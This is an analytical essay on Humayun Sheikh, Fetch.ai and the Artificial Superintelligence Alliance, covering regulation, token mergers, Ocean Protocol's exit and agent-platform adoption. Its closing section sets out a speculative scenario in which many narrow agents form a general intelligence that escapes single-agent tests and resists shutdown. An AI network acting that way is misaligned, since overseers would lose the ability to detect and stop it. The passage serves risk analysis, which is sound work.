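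Banks had a better reason for caution than the "stigma" he described. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, has warned that banks serving crypto firms that do regulated business without authorization are handling the proceeds of crime, which can itself be an offence. This doesn't justify turning away a lawful company, but a bank that can't cheaply tell which crypto firms are lawful may decide to refuse them all.

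The move to Dubai also coincided with the insolvency of Fetch.ai's UK company, which entered administration on 23 January 2024. In a company statement eight days later, *CEO Humayun Sheikh Reaffirms Fetch.ai's Stability in Light of Recent Misreports* (2024), Sheikh called the relocation of the headquarters "procedural", and Fetch.ai said a journalist had misunderstood a restructuring. The administrators, quoted by Briggs, blamed the UK company's failure mainly on "critical financial constraints". Its sole shareholder had declined to provide more money after the court order in the Wonop case. Bitcoinist reported that Sheikh also said the company "was running on borrowed money".

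These accounts can all be true. The UK company failed over a debt from a contract dispute, so its failure is not evidence that regulation drove Fetch.ai out of Britain. But Fetch.ai says it had already announced the relocation by then, and British banks and crypto rules may well have been the reason for the move.

Britain has since provided much of the clarity he wanted on crypto. The FCA published its final rules in mid-2026, according to BCLP's *The FCA's final crypto regime*, and they take effect on 25 October 2027. Firms that serve ordinary customers in Britain will need British authorization, as Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View* (2025) explains. Some companies will still prefer the Gulf. *Are the UK and Europe Losing their Crypto Asset Crowns?* (Basu Majumdar, 2026) describes crypto businesses as "jurisdiction shopping" for quick authorization and easy compliance.

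The second half of the double whammy has hardly arrived for AI. In July 2024 the British government said it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. *AI Regulation*, by Bollans, Llewellyn and Lewis, reports that by December 2025 the government had published no bill, and Britain had no dedicated AI statute or specific duty for AI systems to log their activity. General laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights still applied. At the governing Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that the government would seek common international safeguards first, using its G20 presidency in 2027.

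In October 2026, however, ministers tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This power bears directly on Sheikh's audit argument because it would let inspectors test a model before it booked or paid for anything, whereas a ledger would only show them what an agent had already done.

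## Superintelligence as the goal and agents as the product, 2024 to 2026

On Thinking Crypto in spring 2024, Sheikh described the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance as combining layers of technology that a developer would otherwise have to collect from separate projects. Fetch.ai's blockchain would keep the records. Ocean Protocol, which made tools for sharing and selling data, would supply the data for training models, and SingularityNET would do the research to improve them. Fetch.ai's agents would connect the models to consumers and to businesses' existing systems. In September 2024 the alliance brought in CUDOS, a network that supplies the computing power the stack also needed.

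A developer would pay for all of this with one token. FET would be renamed ASI, and holders of the other two tokens would get roughly 0.433 ASI for each token they converted. Sheikh denied that issuing so many new tokens would dilute existing holders. He argued that the other two projects were bringing in value of their own, so "the cake becomes bigger, the piece stays the same". His argument holds if the projects are worth as much as the tokens issued for them and stay in the alliance.

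The "one governance" he promised was fairly loose. Members shared a token and a governing council, but any of them could leave. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, token conversion was voluntary and each project's foundation kept its own governance. Sheikh said he hadn't wanted to change how people managed the foundations. The crypto site Yellow lists Goertzel as the alliance's chief executive and Sheikh as its chairman, with Ocean's Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy also on the council.

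### What he meant by superintelligence, and what he has said about alignment

Sheikh treated AGI as an extension of the research layer, a matter of making models "understand properly". Superintelligence would come next and would be "way better than humans", meaning faster, more specialized and better at making predictions. These definitions are looser than the usual ones, which depend on the range of tasks a system can do, and he offered no test for when either had arrived. He said superintelligence was "down the line" and that the alliance would sell products in the meantime.

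The alliance seems unlikely to reach superintelligence by training ever larger models. Sheikh had said that this took the money of a Microsoft or a Google, and VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that Fetch.ai had 70 staff and had raised about $60 million. The remaining options are cheaper techniques or some combination of smaller systems, and Sheikh mentioned both. In 2024 he hoped for neurosymbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, and in 2025 he said that "one large model isn't enough — you need specialists". Neither idea is silly, but he didn't explain how combining weather, hotel and taxi agents would produce superintelligence and not just a convenient service.

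The topics listed in the notes for Sheikh's March 2024 Epicenter interview include alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In one exchange, possibly from the alignment discussion, someone objected that agents could get hacked. Sheikh answered that an attacker would have to hack every agent, just as a thief would have to hack every wallet.

That answer is about security, but an agent that nobody has hacked can still do harm by pursuing a badly stated goal. It also assumes that agents fail one at a time, which is doubtful when many run on the same language model and share its weaknesses. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for hosting and finding agents. They found that it managed passwords and other secrets by account rather than by agent, so someone who broke into a developer's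 account might reach all of that developer's agents.

Sheikh came closer to discussing alignment on Thinking Crypto, when he predicted that prompt engineering would give way to "objective engineering", the skill of giving an AI the right objectives. The term fits part of the alignment problem, because a stated objective can leave out things the person wants. A traveller who asks for the cheapest possible trip, for example, doesn't want to sleep at the station. The other part is whether the system adopts the objective it was given. His fear of an AGI that "builds the wrong model in itself" seems to be about this, but his remedy was to make the system visible to outsiders, and he didn't propose a way to train or test it.

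### Lower ambitions in 2025

In 2025 Sheikh said that decentralized AI did not need to compete with OpenAI, only to be available. A year earlier he had set a higher standard, wanting it to match centralized AI for efficiency. The newer position is easier to defend, because an alternative can restrain a dominant company even if few people use it, as long as customers who dislike a price rise or a new policy can switch. But they would switch only to something good enough, so "available" can't mean much less than "competitive" if the aim is to limit corporate power. A group that doesn't need to compete with OpenAI is also unlikely to reach superintelligence before OpenAI does.

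Sheikh was also sceptical about some of the ideas in his own industry. He dismissed talk of agents forming their own organizations as a story for raising money. In August 2025, in remarks published by FXStreet, he said that most crypto projects "don't have substance" and that agentic systems had so far produced "a lot of gimmicky stuff". He had already criticized meme coins in 2024, but his complaint about agentic systems was more striking because he had worked on agents for most of a decade. He described his own project in far more modest terms than superintelligence, as a search engine that could connect "business and influencers".

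His company used less restrained language. *The Dawn of the Age of Agents* (2025), an unsigned Fetch.ai article, describes agents that "think, negotiate, and act on our behalf" in a "self-evolving digital ecosystem". Sheikh also continued to promote the token. The topics for *Humayun Sheikh, CEO of Fetch.ai, on AI Agents in Crypto*, a CryptoNews Podcast episode, include "Why is $FET undervalued?", although the host probably chose that wording.

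The change was real but limited. Sheikh was selling agents years before the alliance, and most of the superintelligence talk came with the merger. Goertzel was still speaking of "decentralized AGI and superintelligence" in November 2025, so the alliance may also have divided the work between him and Sheikh.

### How a request passes through the products

That month Fetch.ai launched three connected products. ASI:One is the personal assistant consumers talk to, Agentverse is the directory where it finds other agents, and Fetch Business lets a company claim and verify an agent under its own name. All three were still at the top of the company's home page, *Search and Discover*, in 2026.

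One sample request on that page is for a four-day trip to Seattle with two children, including walkable hotels and child-friendly food. Going by VentureBeat's description, ASI:One would first look up stored details about the family, such as their budget, diet, favourite airline and free dates. It keeps these in knowledge graphs, which are structured records of facts and how they relate, with a separate set for each user. Sheikh called the graphs a "deterministic backbone", because a stored fact doesn't vary from one answer to the next as a language model's output can. This is a modest version of the neurosymbolic idea from 2024.

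ASI:One then splits the request into tasks and uses the descriptions in Agentverse to choose an agent for each. The hotel's agent returns available rooms, and the airline's agent returns flights. The family approves or changes the plan. Users can pay through Visa, the payments company Skyfire or a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a steady value. They can set a spending limit or choose to approve each purchase.

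The plan for payments also changed. In 2024 every service in the stack was going to run on one token, but Dey and Viradecha list FET as one way for agents to pay each other, alongside ordinary money through Stripe and a dollar stablecoin. This makes the product easier to use, since a family booking a hotel has no reason to want FET, but it weakens the case for the token.

The home page displays the logos of Hilton, Nike, Marriott and other large brands, but this doesn't show that any of them runs an agent there. VentureBeat reported that Fetch.ai had reserved thousands of brand names in anticipation of demand.

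### Who controls the names

If anyone can publish an agent called Hilton, somebody will publish a fake one and collect card numbers. To prevent this, Fetch.ai's verification scheme requires the hotel company to prove its identity by adding a short piece of code to its website, which only the site's owner should be able to do. The company's agent then gets a badge and a handle such as @Hilton.

Sheikh compared Agentverse to the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and the company compared Fetch Business to the bodies that register domains and certify websites. These comparisons only partly support his case, because the domain name system is coordinated by a non-profit, ICANN, and many competing companies sell domains and issue certificates. In the agent version, one company reserves the names, awards the badges, runs the directory and supplies the assistant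 that chooses between the results, which makes it the kind of middleman he had hoped agents would make unnecessary. It would have to decide whether @Delta belonged to the airline or the maker of taps, and it would have an obvious incentive to favour agents that paid for promotion.

Sheikh has a partial answer, because agents built with any software can join Agentverse and anybody can read the Almanac, its underlying register of agents. A rival could build another search engine on the same register. Proof of identity also depends on control of a domain, so Fetch.ai can't easily fake it. Sheikh told VentureBeat that "Fetch is building the Google of agents", and the company's power, like much of Google's, would come mainly from being the place where everyone looks.

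A more decentralized design already exists. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google created and the Linux Foundation now governs, a business publishes an "agent card" at a standard address on its own website. The card is a small file describing what the agent does and how to contact it. The business doesn't need anyone to grant it a name, because it already owns the domain. People would still need a search engine to find the right card, but several search engines could compete.

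### Ocean's exit

On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and left the alliance with immediate effect. It said it wanted independent funding and control over its token's economics, including a plan to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens. By then, holders had converted about 81% of the OCEAN supply into FET, The Block reported, and 37,334 addresses still held the rest.

The alliance at first replied mildly that "transitions are natural," and Fetch.ai said the alliance had always rested on voluntary cooperation. The board of Superintelligence Alliance Ltd then took a much harder line, saying that Ocean was apparently in breach of its contractual obligations to Fetch.ai and SingularityNET and had hurt the token price. It also suspended the bridge through which the remaining holders could convert their tokens. Sheikh was the alliance's chairman, but these were the board's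 words, not his own.

Much of the argument was about tokens set aside for Ocean's community. The Superintelligence Alliance pointed out in *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* that Ocean had described about 700 million OCEAN as incentives for contributors. On 1 July 2025, 661 million were converted into FET. Ocean said these belonged to OceanDAO, a separate body that the foundation did not control. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is supposed to make decisions through its members' votes. OceanDAO had moved its assets to a Cayman Islands company whose sole director was Pon, although several people held the keys to the wallet. The alliance asked where the vote authorizing all this was.

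Fetch.ai's American company and three token holders sued in New York on 4 November. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* reports that they accuse Ocean's side of selling about 263 million of the resulting FET, more than 10% of the circulating supply, and of misleading holders about who controlled it. Ocean's lawyer called it a "very strange lawsuit" that seemed "designed for consumption on social media". *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026), a news analysis that may be machine-written, reports that Ocean said it left because Fetch.ai was pressing it to convert all the treasury tokens, and that it called the alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow". Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this.

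Whoever is right about the contracts, the dispute is awkward for Sheikh's arguments. His company was telling a court that a few people had controlled a supposedly decentralized organization. As he had said, the blockchain let anyone watch the tokens move, but that didn't give holders a way to stop the transfers. The alliance's board could also close the bridge without a vote by the people who needed it.

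Ocean's departure also weakened his dilution argument. Ocean was meant to bring value to the alliance, but it left after most of its holders had received their FET. The alliance said the departure wouldn't affect its core technology. If so, the data layer can't have been very tightly integrated, even though Sheikh had described it a year and a half earlier as one of the things every developer needed.

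### How his forecasts turned out

Sheikh told Thinking Crypto, "we hope over the next twelve months to be the chain for AI". That hope had not been met by spring 2025. ASI Chain, the blockchain the alliance is building for the purpose, was still a test network in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dey and Viradecha, with a full launch planned for late that year. Fetch.ai's existing chain was in use. Hayes reports over 34 million transactions on it in 2025, about one a second, but doesn't say how many were related to AI.

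He did better on programming. In 2024 he said that one developer with AI tools could probably do the work of ten, though he conceded that AI couldn't yet write and test code without help. AI agents now often finish programming tasks, including testing, that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he was right about the direction and early to say it so plainly. Whether ten is the right number depends on what is counted. A developer may produce ten times as much code but less than ten times as much useful software, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

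He expected a second step in which people would state an objective and Fetch.ai's framework would assemble the agents, so that hardly anyone would need to write code. His company was still offering help with coding in January 2026, when it launched a new version of its coding assistant with the line that building agents "shouldn't feel like navigating a minefield".

In June 2025 Sheikh forecast that every website and business would have an agent within twelve months, which proved badly wrong. In July 2026, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reported a check of 20,185 working web addresses belonging to companies that offer software interfaces. Only 65 providers had published an agent card. Ten of the cards passed every structural check, and 41 had faults that kept other agents from reading them reliably.

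The 0.3% figure somewhat understates the share of companies with a card, because one company can have several addresses. A business can also have an agent without publishing a card. But these are technology companies, which should be ahead of the average restaurant or plumber in adopting agents, and no reasonable adjustment would bring the share up to every business.

### Registered agents and used ones

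Counts of the agents on Fetch.ai's own platform differ widely. VentureBeat gave the company's figure of more than two million in November 2025, and the company itself wrote of "nearly 3 million active agents" that month. Dey and Viradecha cite a count of just over 36,000 in the Almanac in March 2026, a little over 1% of the larger figure. Hayes suggests that the company's total includes simple marketplace listings, which would explain much of the gap but would make "active" a poor description. Neither count measures how many of the agents are used.

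Sheikh acknowledged the general problem, telling VentureBeat that "Ninety percent of AI agents never get used because there's no discovery layer". He gave no source for the number, and the explanation is convenient for a company that sells discovery. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a different blockchain registry, ERC-8004, and classed only 0.9% of the registrations as genuine agents. Nearly half were empty placeholders, which often couldn't be reached. Another 47% were working templates that hardly anyone returned to after registering them. Better search won't help agents that do nothing. If Agentverse is at all similar, a good part of the problem is that people register agents cheaply and in bulk without building anything useful.

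The platform is also unfinished. Dey and Viradecha looked at 204 documented functions that developers could call and found 29 fully working with an ordinary access key and 15 more that needed special authentication or settings. Many others returned errors. They also listed 62 missing capabilities, including better memory for agents and tools for monitoring them. They still considered Agentverse the most complete platform of its kind in production, and compared it to Amazon's cloud business in 2006, which then had three basic services.

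### The 2026 conference and the risk from many agents

Sheikh was on the programme of a New York conference on 4 May 2026, which Fetch.ai sponsored at the gold level. The company's announcement, *AI Agent Conference 2026*, lists him in the Grand Ballroom, where the session was "Fully Autonomous: The Next Chapter Begins". The announcement doesn't report what he said, and there seems to be no public transcript, so it is unclear whether he addressed the missed forecast, which then had a month left to run.

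The session's title raises a safety question that Sheikh mostly doesn't discuss in interviews. Gharbawi argues in *The gathering swarm*, a personal opinion post on a blog for Bank of England staff, that AGI might emerge from many narrow agents working together, without anyone building it as a single system. It could develop gradually, so there might be no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Tests of individual agents could miss it, because each might be harmless alone. If the group caused damage, it would be hard to say who was liable.

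Gharbawi is speculating, and accepts that today's multi-agent systems lack the agency that general intelligence would require. Keeping thousands of agents working towards one goal is also difficult. But the scenario is close to what Sheikh says he wants, which is for specialist agents to find one another and act together across companies.

His proposed ledger would help somewhat, because investigators could see which agents had dealt with each other and trace a chain of payments. They couldn't do that if every company kept its own private logs. They would still need a way to recognize a dangerous ability that the group had but no single agent did, and the power to interrupt it. Gharbawi counts it as a strength of distributed systems that other parts can take over when one fails. That helps when a hotel's agent goes offline, but it would make a harmful network harder to shut down.
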